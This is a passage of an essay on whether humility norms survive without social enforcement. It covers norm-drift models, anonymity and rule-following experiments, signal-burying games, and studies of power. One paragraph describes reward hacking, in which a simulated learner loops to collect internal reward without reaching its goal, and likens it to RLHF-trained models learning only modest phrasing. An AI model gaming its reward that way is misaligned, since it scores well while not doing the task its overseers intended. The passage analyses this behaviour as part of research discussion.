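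The norm doesn't recover by itself. If self-elevation stopped bringing any benefit after the 50 steps, he would go from 6 to 5 and stay there, because 5 is now what he thinks is right. The steady climb also depends on each extra unit of self-elevation bringing as much benefit as the last. If the benefit peaked at some level, his norm would approach that level and stop there.

He also drifts because he considers only the present step. Under his original norm, an action of 6 would have had a utility of 6 − 18 = −12, and he would have rejected it. If he foresaw the drift, he could refuse to elevate himself at all, giving up half a unit of utility per step. Maimonides gave a similar reason for demanding extreme humility. A strict rule may therefore be better than a moderate one for someone who is no longer subject to enforcement.

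Nobody knows how fast people's norms really change, and the result depends heavily on α₁. With α₁ at 0, the man would choose x = 1 forever and always think it slightly wrong. Gavrilets defines the A₂ term to include the discomfort of disapproval and the material losses from punishment. Lee's A₂ would have included the mockery of his ox. So setting A₂ to zero describes a ruler whom nobody can punish only if he has also stopped minding what people think.

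### Boasting needs an audience

The example treats the benefit of self-elevation as a single quantity, but that benefit has at least two parts. One is admiration, which a boaster can get only if somebody hears him and he cares what that person thinks. The other is privilege, such as more meat, obedience, or getting his way in a dispute. Privilege is useful to him whether or not he cares what anyone thinks.

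Suppose 0.8 of the one unit of benefit is admiration for its own sake and 0.2 is privilege. If the man stops caring what others think, the peer terms and the value of admiration both disappear. He then chooses x = 0.2, less than the 0.25 he chose under enforcement. He is slightly more modest at first because losing the need for approval removed most of his reason to boast as well as the restraint.

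The gain doesn't last. His behaviour is still 0.2 above his norm, so the norm rises by 0.02 each step. He passes his old level after three steps and reaches 1.2 after 50. His modesty would last indefinitely only if privilege were worth nothing to him either.

By contrast, a ruler may be safe from criticism but still love applause. He keeps the full benefit of one unit but no longer has the restraint, so he starts at x = 1 and drifts five times as fast. In this example, that is worse than being indifferent.

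Even an indifferent person may boast to get something from his listeners, such as votes or a rival's retreat. He can also have perfect display modesty while taking privileges, as when a chief silently takes the best meat and ignores every objection.

### A learner that rewards itself

These equations assume that a person already has a norm and leave open how his mind produces the reward for following it. Gonzalez-Cabrera (2022), in *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, notes that models in which gossip and ostracism favour internalization generally aren't meant to describe the mechanism. In *Value Internalization* (2024), Rong and Kleiman-Weiner propose one and test it in a simulation. Their learner builds an internalized social reward (ISR) model of a caregiver's approval, and the learner's utility is:

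U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

R_e is reward from the environment, such as the penalty for effort. R_s is social reward from the caregiver, and R_i is internal reward from the ISR model. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when absent, so internal reward replaces social reward as soon as the caregiver leaves.

The learner moves around a five-by-five grid that contains three obstacles and a green square, all placed at random. Each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045. The caregiver gives a reward of 0.4 whenever the learner reaches the green square, which is otherwise not worth reaching. After 6,000 episodes of up to 20 steps each, the caregiver leaves permanently.

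After its caregiver left, a learner without an ISR model soon stopped going to the green square, because it was still learning and found that moving carried a penalty and no longer earned a reward. In Kelman's terms, it had only been complying. A learner with an ISR model kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

The ISR model is a neural network trained on the social rewards that the learner received while the caregiver was present. It predicts the immediate reward for an action in a given situation. Predicting this reward is simpler than working out a whole route, so the model may transfer better to new situations. To test this, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained learners on grids with one obstacle and then moved them to grids with five, without the caregiver. Learners that kept practising with their internal reward did better than those that stopped learning, and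 did not differ significantly from learners that still received the caregiver's real rewards.

In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner for helping a second agent reach the green square. A boulder blocked the second agent's path, and only the learner could move it. After the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes, a learner without an ISR model stopped helping, while one with an ISR model kept clearing the path in new grids. This continued helping is closer to equal regard than to display modesty, since the learner makes an effort for another agent without external reward. But the simulation doesn't test whether the learner would listen to the other agent or give up an advantage over it.

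When the ISR model was trained on only a twelfth of the data, its predictions were inconsistent. After the caregiver left, the learner collected more internal reward but reached the square less often, because it had found a way to get the reward by moving in loops. This is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure of success without doing what the measure stands for.

A humility norm could fail in the same way. A child whom adults praise for saying "I'm no good at it" might come to enjoy saying this for its own sake, and repeat it all his life while looking down on everyone. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner raise a related problem. If the caregiver had rewarded the learner for moving the boulder instead of for the other agent's success, the learner would have concluded that moving boulders was the goal. To avoid this, a learner has to work out why people approve of something. Tomazo's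 explanation of the insults helps a young hunter do this.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare their method with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI language models. Human raters compare a model's answers, their judgments train a reward model, and the reward model trains the language model. Modesty learned this way could also be a habit of modest phrasing, if that is what the raters rewarded.

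### What keeps the internal reward in place

After its enforcers leave, a norm can change in the worked example but not in the grid simulation. In the example, the man adjusts his norm to fit his behaviour, so a small temptation can gradually change what he values. In the simulation, the ISR model learns only from the caregiver's rewards, so it stops changing once the caregiver has gone. The learner has to fit its behaviour to its internal reward and cannot adjust the reward to fit its behaviour. It also faces little temptation to give up, since all it would gain is avoiding the penalty for moving.

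But a powerful person is rarely alone. In the simulation's terms, P is often 1 for him, and flatterers may reward him for boasting. If his ISR model kept learning from them, it would come to predict approval for boasting, and he would feel entitled to boast even in private. If it stopped learning, it would keep his childhood modesty, along with any mistakes in it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has raised a similar dilemma about whether an AI's learned rewards should keep updating.

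The simulation also tests only the caregiver's absence, and the equation doesn't determine what an agent indifferent to approval would do. If indifference removed only R_s, the internal reward could continue. But R_i is a prediction of approval, and it might be rewarding only because approval is. In that case, an indifferent agent would lose both rewards and stop going to the green square, like the learner that had no ISR model. The experiment can't show which possibility describes human guilt and pride, though the answer matters a great deal for modesty.

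Neither Gavrilets nor Rong and Kleiman-Weiner consider an agent that can deliberately revise its own norm or internal reward. An economic model by Rabin, which Gavrilets and colleagues describe, comes closer. In it, a person chooses his action and moral belief together to maximize utility, but holding a morally wrong belief causes psychological discomfort that lowers his utility. Suppose the man in the example could choose his norm this way after his peers left. If wrong beliefs did not lower his utility, he would raise his norm without limit. If a norm of y lowered his utility by ½y², he would settle on a norm of 1 and an action of 2.

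In that version, only the harm from holding a wrong belief keeps his norm from rising further, so the outcome depends on whether he can remove that harm too and on how he judges the change. He should remove it if he judges by how satisfied he would be afterwards, but keep it if he judges his later conduct by his present norm, because a life of self-elevation looks terrible by that norm.

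## Modesty and rule-following when nobody is watching

Experimenters can approximate the loss of social enforcement by letting people answer questions or make choices anonymously. A few such experiments measured modesty, mostly by comparing how highly Japanese and Western students rate themselves. The larger ones measured obedience to an arbitrary rule or generosity to strangers, so they apply to humility norms only by analogy.

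### Paying for an honest self-assessment

Japanese participants often rate their own abilities as average or slightly worse, while Westerners tend to rate theirs as better than average. The Japanese participants do this even on anonymous questionnaires, which might suggest that they have internalized belief modesty. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi instead proposed that self-effacement is a default strategy for avoiding offense. In his view, people who rely on it every day also use it when there is nobody to offend, unless they have a reason not to.

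Suzuki and Yamagishi (2004), in *An experimental study of self-effacement and self-enhancement among the Japanese*, asked 110 participants to answer 20 questions presented as a test of cognitive ability, then judge whether they had scored above or below their school's average. Those whose pay did not depend on this judgement were self-effacing, but those who were offered a bonus for judging correctly were not.

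Yamagishi and colleagues extended the comparison to Americans in 2012. Without a bonus, the Japanese were self-effacing, while the Americans, especially the men, overrated themselves. With a bonus, the difference between the countries was no longer significant, according to *Default or Reactance?* (Duttle and Shichijo, 2015).

Duttle and Shichijo ran a similar test with 100 German and 50 Japanese students. The students solved up to ten visual puzzles and then guessed which fifth of their group they ranked in. A correct guess earned them four euros or the equivalent in yen. In the main comparison, 48% of the Germans and 38% of the Japanese placed themselves too high, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

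This is weaker support for Yamagishi than it looks. The comparison included only 26 Japanese students, and a larger share of them than of the German students were men, who are usually thought to be more overconfident. After adjustment for sex, the Japanese students placed themselves about 0.6 of a quintile lower, relative to their actual results, than the Germans did (p = .08). The same students had also rated their mathematics and fitness without being paid for accuracy, and the two nationalities did not differ significantly on those ratings either. It is therefore hard to say that paying for accuracy closed a gap between them.

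The rest of the students had first answered three questions about how German or Japanese they felt. In this group, the Japanese rated their mathematics and fitness well below average when nothing depended on the answer, and the Germans rated theirs above average. On the paid puzzles the pattern reversed, with 63% of the Japanese and 35% of the Germans placing themselves too high. Duttle and Shichijo think a reminder of nationality strengthens people's default response when they answer without much thought, but makes them defy the stereotype when they think carefully. That may be right, though this group had only 24 Japanese students, and the paid and unpaid questions concerned different abilities.

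Each of these experiments measured self-ratings within a single session. They suggest that people can remain self-effacing without an audience when they lose nothing by it, but that a few euros may be enough to make them stop.

### Was private belief ever part of the norm?

The bonus experiments may show that modesty is a public default that people drop once it costs them something. Or the norm may only ever have required display modesty. In that case, the participants who earned a bonus broke no rule, because giving an experimenter an honest estimate in private is not boasting. Similarly, a Ju/'hoansi hunter could win a bet on the true weight of his giraffe and still follow the norm by calling it tiny back at camp.

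Some evidence suggests that East Asians think better of themselves than they say. Yamaguchi and colleagues (2007) gave students at seven universities in Japan, China and the United States a computer test of implicit self-esteem. It measures how readily people associate themselves with good things, without asking what they think of themselves. According to ScienceBlog, scores were highly positive in all three countries and highest in Japan. Yamaguchi concluded that ordinary East Asians know they view themselves very positively, but that a modesty norm keeps them from saying so publicly.

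The test can't fully support that conclusion. Someone with belief modesty can still like himself a great deal, so he may quickly associate himself with pleasant words without believing that he is good at anything.

*Interjudge Agreement, Self-Enhancement, and Liking* gives some reason to think Japanese self-criticism is sincere. Heine and Renshaw had members of school clubs rate themselves and one another in groups of five. Overall, the Japanese students were self-critical and the Americans self-enhancing, and both biases were larger for more desirable traits. But nobody paid the students for accuracy, so modesty as a default strategy could produce the same pattern. People following a modesty norm may also rate their friends more highly than they privately think is deserved, which would make their self-ratings look harsher by comparison.

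Researchers who study modest conduct tend to treat it as separate from belief. In *The Added Value of Worldviews over Self-Views*, Chen, Ng and colleagues measured it with items such as "Deny my own strengths in front of others", which people can do only if they think they have some. General beliefs about the world, such as whether hard work is rewarded, helped predict modest behaviour even after the researchers accounted for how people saw themselves. Participants, their parents and their close friends agreed about how much the participants avoided attention, but their ratings of self-effacement and of praising others differed significantly.

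Japanese people also adjust their modesty to the listener. Ishiguro and Murakami (2007), in *The effects of interpersonal relationships on self-effacement*, found in a representative survey that they efface themselves more to neighbours and acquaintances than to spouses, colleagues or best friends. This pattern makes more sense if people efface themselves to avoid giving offence than if they have a low opinion of themselves, which they would probably share with a best friend.

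The evidence therefore suggests that the norm applies to conduct more than belief, at least in Japan. This makes the bonus experiments weaker evidence against lasting modesty, because they didn't test whether people abandon modest conduct. A better test would ask people to describe themselves anonymously to strangers who will choose one of them for a well-paid job. Boasting could then help them get the job, but nobody could hold it against them later. If some people still held back, that would suggest their modesty is more than a habit of answering questionnaires politely.

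On either reading, a lifetime under a modesty norm seems to have done little to lower these students' private opinion of their abilities. Gebauer and colleagues similarly found that Christians thought highly of their own goodness despite religious teaching against pride.

### Hiding merits to impress people

Some people hide their merits even when doing so seems wasteful. Donors in the United States made 17 anonymous gifts of more than $10 million each in 2017, and Maimonides considered anonymous giving especially virtuous. If people gave only to improve their reputations, they would have no reason to conceal their names.

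Hoffman, Hilbe and Nowak (2018) explain such behaviour with a mathematical model they call the signal-burying game. A sender wants a receiver to accept him as a partner. He is of high, medium or low quality, and only he knows which. Selective receivers want only high-quality partners, while easygoing receivers also accept medium ones. The sender can stay silent, or he can pay for a signal of his quality, such as a university degree or a large donation. He can then display the signal openly or bury it (make it hard to notice). Receivers discover a buried signal only some of the time, but when they do, they can tell he tried to hide it.

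Low-quality senders can't afford the signal. If medium senders display theirs and high-quality senders bury theirs, selective receivers learn to reject anyone who displays a signal and to accept anyone whose buried signal they discover. Easygoing receivers accept both. A high-quality sender then does better by burying his signal if:

r(qₛaₛ + qₑaₑ) ≥ qₑaₑ

Here r is the chance that a receiver discovers the sender's buried signal, qₛ and qₑ are the shares of selective and easygoing receivers, and aₛ and aₑ are the sender's gains from partnering with each. The left side is the sender's expected gain from burying the signal, which can attract both kinds of receiver but often goes unnoticed. The right side is the gain from displaying it, which everyone notices but only easygoing receivers reward.

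Hoffman and colleagues ran simulations in which half the receivers were selective, a buried signal had a one-in-three chance of discovery, and the signal cost 1. A high-quality sender gained 12 from a selective partner and 3 from an easygoing one, while a medium sender gained 4 from either. The sender's expected gain, after paying for the signal, is then:

| Sender | Displays the signal | Buries the signal |
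|---|---|---|
| High quality | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Medium quality | 1 | 0.33 |

High-quality senders do better by hiding their merits and medium-quality senders by showing them, so neither gains by switching. This happens because high-quality senders value selective partners more. In other versions of the game, it can happen because their merits are more likely to be discovered.

On this account, a modest person shows that he doesn't need to impress everybody. He may be confident that people will hear about his success anyway, or he may care only about those who will look closely enough to find it. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of an academic who constantly mentions her awards. She may seem more interested in fame than in science, and so look like a worse choice for editor or dean.

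Their model also predicts a limit to modesty: when senders can choose how deeply to bury a signal, high-quality senders bury it only as far as they must to distinguish themselves from medium-quality ones. Hoffman and colleagues point out that donations are never fully anonymous, since the recipient and the donor's close friends often know. An anonymous donor may therefore give up the public's admiration while keeping that of the people whose opinion he values.

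Because medium senders brag in this version of the game, it describes modesty among an elite better than a norm that everyone follows. Quillien (2019) showed in *Universal modesty in signal-burying games* that the game can also settle into a state where everyone who has a signal buries it. This can happen if receivers are so much more likely to discover a high-quality sender's buried signal than a medium sender's that most of the buried signals they discover come from high-quality senders. A medium sender then buries his signal too, because selective receivers who discover it will accept him along with the high-quality senders. In simulations where the conditions for this state held, 93% of high-quality senders and 87% of medium ones buried their signals.

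Quillien's version fits the Ju/'hoansi fairly well. A hunter who has killed a giraffe can safely say that he saw nothing much, since half the camp will have to help carry it home. His modesty delays news of his success by a day at most, and it shows everyone that he knows how to behave. But Quillien's game doesn't account for the insults that follow, or for the fear that a proud hunter will become violent.

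If nobody is left to impress, a sender in the game does best to stay silent, because signalling would only lower his payoff. He neither boasts nor goes to any trouble to hide what he has done, and if he had been generous only for the sake of his reputation, he would also stop giving. A high-quality sender who lost only his selective audience would start to brag. With the numbers above, if every receiver were easygoing, he would gain 2 by displaying his signal and nothing by burying it.

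These predictions concern what people would eventually learn to do, and an individual may react much more slowly. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that learning or evolution has shaped people's tastes and moral intuitions, so a modest person need not be calculating whom he will impress. Someone who sincerely dislikes boasting might still dislike it on a desert island, even if people originally acquired the distaste because it made them attractive partners. A game about strategies can't show how long the distaste would last.

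### A red light with nobody around

Experiments on rule-following give a better idea of how people behave when a norm goes against their self-interest and nobody enforces it. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports experiments with 14,034 people, almost all recruited online in the United States. None of the experiments concerned modesty.

In the main task, the participant moved a circle across a screen, past a traffic light, to a finishing line. He started with 20 units, worth one dollar in total, and lost one per second until he finished. The light stayed red for 12 seconds. The instructions included a rule to wait for green, but also made clear that he would earn the most by going as fast as possible. Going through the red light harmed nobody and carried no punishment, and the researchers could not identify the online participants.

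Even so, 70% of participants waited at the traffic light. Among people who first had to answer questions about how much they would earn by waiting or not waiting, 58% waited. In an abstract version, with a grey area and a cross in place of the traffic light, 60% waited, so the result does not depend on people's habits at real traffic lights. Those who waited gave up about half of what they could have earned.

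The researchers tested how much of this came from respect for the rule itself and how much from social expectations, meaning people's beliefs about what others do and approve of. They asked further participants to decide in advance whether they would wait in each of five situations, from one where hardly anybody disapproved of breaking the rule to one where almost everybody did. The share who would wait rose from 35% to 56% as disapproval increased. When the situations instead varied in how many other people waited, the share rose from 29% to 56%.

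Combining these results with a later repetition, Gächter and colleagues estimate that about 23% of people follow the rule whatever others do or think, and that about 30% follow it only if enough other people do or approve; many of the rest never wait. For humility norms, the distinction between unconditional and conditional followers matters more than the headline figure. An agent indifferent to other people would not act on social expectations, so if modesty worked like this rule, only a group like the 23% would provide evidence of what such an agent might do.

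Even in that group, some participants may have waited to please the experimenter, who had stated the rule. Gächter and colleagues reply that a rule is by nature a demand that someone behave in a certain way, and that they meant to study how people respond to that demand. This is a fair defence of an experiment about rules, but it leaves open whether people would follow a rule that they did not associate with anyone whose wishes mattered to them. Participants who waited were more prone to shame than those who didn't, which suggests that imagined disapproval may influence people who are alone.

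In one set of experiments, 55% of participants waited at the light when breaking the rule affected nobody, and 61% waited when breaking it cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross. Adding a 10% chance of losing all their earnings made almost no difference, while a 90% chance raised the figure to 78%. Most of the people who would obey under heavy punishment therefore obeyed without any threat of it. But participants could gain only about 60 cents by ignoring the light, and someone who waits 12 seconds to follow a rule might still break it to get a promotion.

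Seeing others break the rule made people less likely to follow it, though most still did. In another experiment, participants did the task alone, then while watching recordings of up to six other people, then alone again. Seeing others wait hardly changed what they did. In groups of at least two, seeing just one person break the rule reduced waiting by about eight percentage points. When all six broke it, 55% of participants still waited, compared with 77% of those who saw nobody. In the last round, when participants were alone again, those who had seen only violations were still about 12 percentage points more likely to break the rule than those who had seen none.

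That agrees with Gavrilets's equations, in which peers' behaviour gradually changes what a person thinks is right. But the recordings lasted less than a minute, and the experiment did not test whether their effect remained the next day.

### Guilt, shame and generosity

People may follow a norm in private because they accept the rule's authority, or because they would feel guilty if they broke it. Psychologists often distinguish guilt, which comes from breaking one's own standards even when alone, from shame, which comes from losing the respect of others.

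*Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (2025), by Catherine Molho and colleagues, tested the two emotions' effects on generosity, not modesty. The 7,978 participants played versions of the dictator game, choosing between a division of money that favoured themselves and one that was better for a stranger. Some knew how each choice would affect the stranger. Others could find out at no cost but did not have to. A third group knew the effects and that the researchers would publish their choices online for the other participants to see.

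*New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 60% of people made the generous choice when they knew the consequences and chose in private. When they could avoid knowing, only 41% did. Information about the consequences made a greater difference to people more prone to guilt. Publishing the choices had a negligible effect, even on people prone to shame and in countries where people placed more weight on shame.

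Most people were generous to a stranger they would never meet, and being seen made them hardly any more generous, which is encouraging for the idea that some norms work without an audience. But the audience was weak, because the researchers published the choices under pseudonyms, for strangers who could do nothing about them. In her summary of the study, *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*, Molho accepts that people might care much more about an audience that could remember their choices and act on them. People living in a Ju/'hoansi camp have an audience of this kind.

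The lower figure of 41% also shows how easily people can escape their own standards. They could act selfishly without deciding that selfishness was acceptable, as long as they avoided looking at the consequences. Boasting may be especially easy to excuse in this way, because listeners seldom show the envy or discouragement it causes, and the boaster can avoid asking. Equal regard is just as vulnerable, since a man who never asks what his neighbours wanted won't discover that he has ignored it.

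### People who don't know they are in an experiment

All the anonymous participants described so far knew that researchers were studying them. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes a dictator game that Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer (2013) ran in Las Vegas with people who didn't know they were being studied. One assistant stood near a bus stop, talking on the phone. Another approached someone waiting there alone, said he was late for a ride to the airport, and offered the person $20 in casino chips that he had no time to cash. The researchers wanted to see whether the person would share the chips with the assistant on the phone.

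Nobody who was unaware of the experiment gave anything away. In laboratory dictator games, almost two-thirds of people offer some of their money to the other player, according to the outline *Winking and Mizer (2013) on a Field Experiment with the Dictator Game* (2016). Winking and Mizer also openly invited people at bus stops near casinos to take part in a study. These people received $20 in chips and two envelopes marked "KEEP" and "GIVE", according to a passage of the paper quoted in *Are all dictator game results artifacts*. They gave some of the chips away, so the difference was not simply that people in Las Vegas are selfish.

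Giving people two envelopes strongly hints that a decent person would put something in each. At the bus stop, most people probably never thought of sharing. In a comment on Decision Science News, Guido Biele objects that experimenters in a laboratory game explicitly introduce the other player, who has also turned up for the experiment, whereas the person at the bus stop was a random stranger or was not introduced at all. If sharing never occurred to people there, the Las Vegas result shows that there is no norm of sharing a lucky gift with whoever is standing nearby, not that people had such a norm and dropped it when they thought nobody was watching.

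The result also varies with the setting. Stoop (2012), in *From the Lab to the Field*, reports another dictator game in which participants behaved very generously without knowing they were in an experiment. Together, the two studies suggest that people who are unaware of an experiment still give when the situation brings a relevant norm to mind, as Kelman predicted for internalized values.

Laboratory games may still be a poor guide to how individuals behave at home. In *Collective Action in Action*, Gurven and Winking compared the games with daily life among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia. Giving in the games did not reliably correlate with sharing food, taking part in work or contributing to a feast. Waiting for green at the on-screen traffic light may likewise not predict whether someone keeps quiet about his successes.

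Modesty has an advantage over sharing because the situation usually reminds a person to be modest. A man can pocket a gift without thinking about generosity, but it is harder for him to tell a stranger about his prizes without noticing that he is doing it. Equal regard, however, often requires a person to notice someone he could overlook, like the assistant at the bus stop.

### How long do habits last without incentives?

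People may keep following a norm purely out of habit. Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand (2016) tested this with cooperation in *Habits of Virtue*. Participants played a series of prisoner's dilemmas, two-player games in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. In one group, a game was very likely to continue for another round with the same partner, so betrayal tended to be punished later and cooperation was the better strategy. In the other group, games usually ended quickly, which favored betrayal.

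Afterwards, everyone played one-off games with strangers, where neither group had any selfish reason to cooperate. Participants from the longer games were more generous and trusting, and more willing to punish selfish players. The effect was strongest among people who tended to rely on intuition. Those who stopped to reason were more likely to notice that the incentives had changed.

This is direct evidence that behaviour learned under enforcement can continue briefly after enforcement ends. It supports the idea that a person raised to be modest might stay modest out of habit. But people who had learned to betray their partners carried that habit over too. If a short series of games can change how people treat strangers, a new environment can presumably change them again. The participants also played the later games immediately, so the experiment can't show whether their habits would have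 lasted a week.

Careful thinkers also showed less carry-over. A habit is useful when a person doesn't check whether it still helps, and self-effacement in the bonus experiments seems to have been that kind of habit. It lasted while the students had no reason to think about their answers. An agent that regularly evaluates its habits is unlikely to stay modest for long out of habit alone, but it could stay modest if it values modesty for its own sake.

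The longest follow-up of rule-following among these experiments is about a month. Gächter and colleagues describe a test in which people sorted balls into two buckets. The rule was to use the blue bucket, though the yellow one earned more. Participants followed the rule 61% of the time in the first session and 62% a month later, and individuals behaved much as they had before. The boys in Freedman's study avoided the robot for about six weeks, and former believers may keep some religious habits for much longer, but neither study measured modesty.

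It is encouraging that rule-following did not decline over a month, but people saw the rule again when they sorted balls the second time. Someone who has left the group that taught him modesty may not hear the rule again for years.

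## What gaining power does to modesty

A powerful person can break norms openly for decades and gain far more than the 60 cents or so that an anonymous participant gains by ignoring an on-screen traffic light. Powerful people are therefore the closest human equivalent to an agent on whom norms can't be enforced, which makes them relevant to debates about extreme imbalances of power, such as the one Steven Byrnes has taken part in.

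The comparison is imperfect because rulers still age, need allies and can lose their positions. The Roman emperor Caligula had no superior, yet officers of his own guard killed him in AD 41, so coalitions against dominators can form in a palace as well as in a camp. Most rulers also want people to admire them. A ruler may therefore act modestly to avoid making enemies, or boast to win admiration. An agent that was both safe from other people and indifferent to their opinion would have neither motive.

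Most experiments on power measure boldness, generosity or selfishness, so they bear on modesty only indirectly.

### Rewards, threats and restraint

*Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) sets out the most influential account of what power does to people, the approach-inhibition theory. According to the theory, power brings rewards and freedom, which make people more inclined to pursue what they want, while a lack of power brings threats, punishment and constraint, which make them more inclined to hold back. The theory therefore predicts that powerful people will feel better, notice rewards more, think more automatically and act with less restraint, and that people with little power will feel worse and deliberate more. In an earlier version of the paper, Keltner and colleagues also predicted that people with little power would pay more attention to other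 people's interests.

Display modesty is a form of restraint, so the theory implies that power weakens it. A hunter who depends on his camp watches how his companions react as he describes his kill, but a chief who doesn't depend on his companions has less reason to. Equal regard could weaken too, if he stops noticing what others want. Both could happen without a change in his values, since he might think boasting is as wrong as ever but not notice that he is doing it.

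Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025), in *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, combined 1,712 results from 813 samples, with 269,534 participants, and found the theory well supported. Power was more strongly linked to approach than to inhibition, and it affected behaviour mostly through emotion. *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), an account from Sabey's university, lists pride, happiness and gratitude among those emotions. Powerful people were more likely to help others and speak up, but also more likely to be aggressive, take risks and commit sexual harassment.

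Sabey compares power to caffeine, which strengthens whatever would normally be there. That may be right, but averaging results across studies can't show it. Researchers would have to measure people's character first and then see how power affects each person.

### Remembered power and real power

Many experiments on power give participants no actual power. For instance, participants write about a time when they had power over someone, and researchers assume that this makes them feel powerful.

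Some well-known findings from this research have not held up. In a 2006 experiment, students who had recalled having power were more likely to draw an E on their foreheads so that it read correctly from their own viewpoint, not an onlooker's. The researchers concluded that power makes people worse at taking another person's point of view. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to reproduce the effect, a failed one by the Many Labs 3 project.

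Another experiment, from 2009 with 113 participants, separated influence over other people from freedom from their influence. The second is closer to being beyond social enforcement. Both seemed to make people bolder, but *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”* reports that neither did in a repeat with 295 participants.

Even a reliable difference between high and low power can be hard to interpret. If powerful participants boast more than powerless ones, the powerful may have become bolder or the powerless more cautious. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018) found in *Low power individuals in social power research* that many studies lacked the control groups needed to draw conclusions about low power, and that researchers mostly attributed effects to high power.

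*Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, by Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell, comes closest to testing whether power makes people indifferent. Its three preregistered studies examined whether people who feel powerful care less about their reputations. In the first two, the usual methods failed to make participants feel more powerful. In the third, a revised method worked, but the researchers found no evidence that feeling powerful reduced concern for reputation. Feeling powerful for a few minutes is very different from ruling for twenty years, so rulers may still become indifferent, but these studies give no reason to expect it.

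Feeling powerful also seems to matter more than holding a powerful position. Wei and Jiao (2024), in *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, combined 245 samples and estimated that felt power accounted for 89% of the variation in bold behaviour that power could explain, and actual power for 11%. A dictator who expects a coup might therefore show more restraint than his position would suggest. But the feeling may not be what makes people bold, since bold people may tend to feel powerful anyway.

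### Generosity with and without an audience

If powerful people are generous mainly because they want admiration, they should give more when others can see. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 14,871 people whom researchers had temporarily made to feel more or less powerful, and found that feeling powerful had no significant overall effect on how helpful or generous people were.

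When others could see what they did, people who felt powerful were about three-quarters of a standard deviation more generous than people who felt powerless. When nobody could see, they were about a third of a standard deviation less generous, though that estimate was not quite statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues also found that feeling powerful increased generosity when the request stressed a benefit to the giver, but not when it stressed a benefit to others.

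That looks like compliance and suggests that powerful people still want approval. But only 23 of the 106 results came from studies that clearly made the act visible or hidden. In five of the 13 results on hidden acts, the published estimate is negative but its confidence interval is entirely or mostly positive, so some of the signs may be wrong. A newer result conflicts with this pattern. In one study of 150 people in *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025), those who felt more powerful gave more in an anonymous dictator game, while those who felt they had higher status gave less.

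### Power over other people's money

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave students at a Swiss business school real power over one another's earnings. In their first experiment, 162 randomly chosen leaders each made one anonymous choice about how to pay themselves and their followers. Leaders with one follower and three options had an estimated 39% chance of making a selfish choice that reduced the group's total earnings, compared with 78% for leaders with three followers and four options.

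The second experiment followed 168 leaders over 15 rounds. First, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader would do. One option gave the leader 100 points and the follower 70, another gave them 90 each, and a third gave the leader 150 and the follower 10. A hundred points were worth two dollars. About 97% chose one of the first two options, and the researchers told everyone the result before the game began.

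After five rounds, 72 of the leaders received two more followers. After ten, they also got a fourth option, which gave the leader 250 points and each follower 10. Among leaders who had earlier rejected the selfish option as irresponsible, 19% of those with extra power never chose selfishly in the last ten rounds, compared with 47% of the others. The estimated chance that a leader with extra power would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%. For the other leaders it stayed at about 14%.

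Weeks earlier, the students had taken a personality test that measured honesty-humility, a trait that includes modesty. Students who scored higher made fewer selfish choices at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty reduced the effect of power. An honest leader might still end up less selfish than a dishonest one because they started out less selfish. Selfishness grew most among leaders who had both extra power and high testosterone.

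Bendahan and colleagues explain their results with a utility function:

U = L + lx − c·max(x − n, 0)

In the model, a leader receives starting pay plus a gain for each unit by which he favours himself. The social norm permits this up to a limit, and each unit beyond the limit causes him psychological discomfort. The discomfort per unit is assumed to fall as his power rises, so a powerful leader minds breaking the norm less.

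However, extra power also changed the temptation. With three followers, the original selfish option hurt each person less, taking 20 points from each instead of 60 from one. The fourth option tripled the leader's gain from one dollar to three, and most of the rise in selfishness came at that point. A leader who would feel two dollars' worth of guilt about any selfish choice would refuse one dollar and accept three without having changed. In practice this may not matter much, since larger temptations are part of having power.

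Power may affect how people think about right and wrong as well as what tempts them. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) ran another experiment with real payments and found that giving leaders more followers made their moral reasoning less principled.

### Does a strong conscience help?

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), used a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment to study moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's self-image. When people felt powerful, those with a weak moral identity acted more in their own interest, while those with a strong one acted less so. The researchers attribute this difference to moral awareness, because feeling powerful made people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a decision and made the others less alert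 to it.

This gives some support to the idea that modesty could survive power if it had become part of how a person sees himself, as in integrated regulation. But it is hard to reconcile with Bendahan's study, which did not find that honesty protected leaders. The two studies measured different traits, and Bendahan's leaders had real power over money, whereas DeCelles and colleagues studied the feeling of power. Where the findings conflict, Bendahan's experiment is probably the better guide to rulers because it involved real power.

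A strong moral identity also isn't the same as humility, since Gebauer's Christians cared about being good and thought highly of their own goodness.

Upbringing may matter too. Nautilus describes research in which feeling powerful made European Americans more selfish and Asian Americans less so. Power made the first group think of words about entitlement and the second think of words about responsibility. That suggests people learn what power is for, and a humility norm might be one way they learn it. But this research also relied on making people feel powerful briefly.

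### Hubris syndrome

Experiments can't give anyone power for ten years. David Owen, a doctor who became Britain's foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson instead studied a century of US presidents and British prime ministers. In 2009 they proposed that holding power can give people a personality disorder they did not have before, and named it hubris syndrome.

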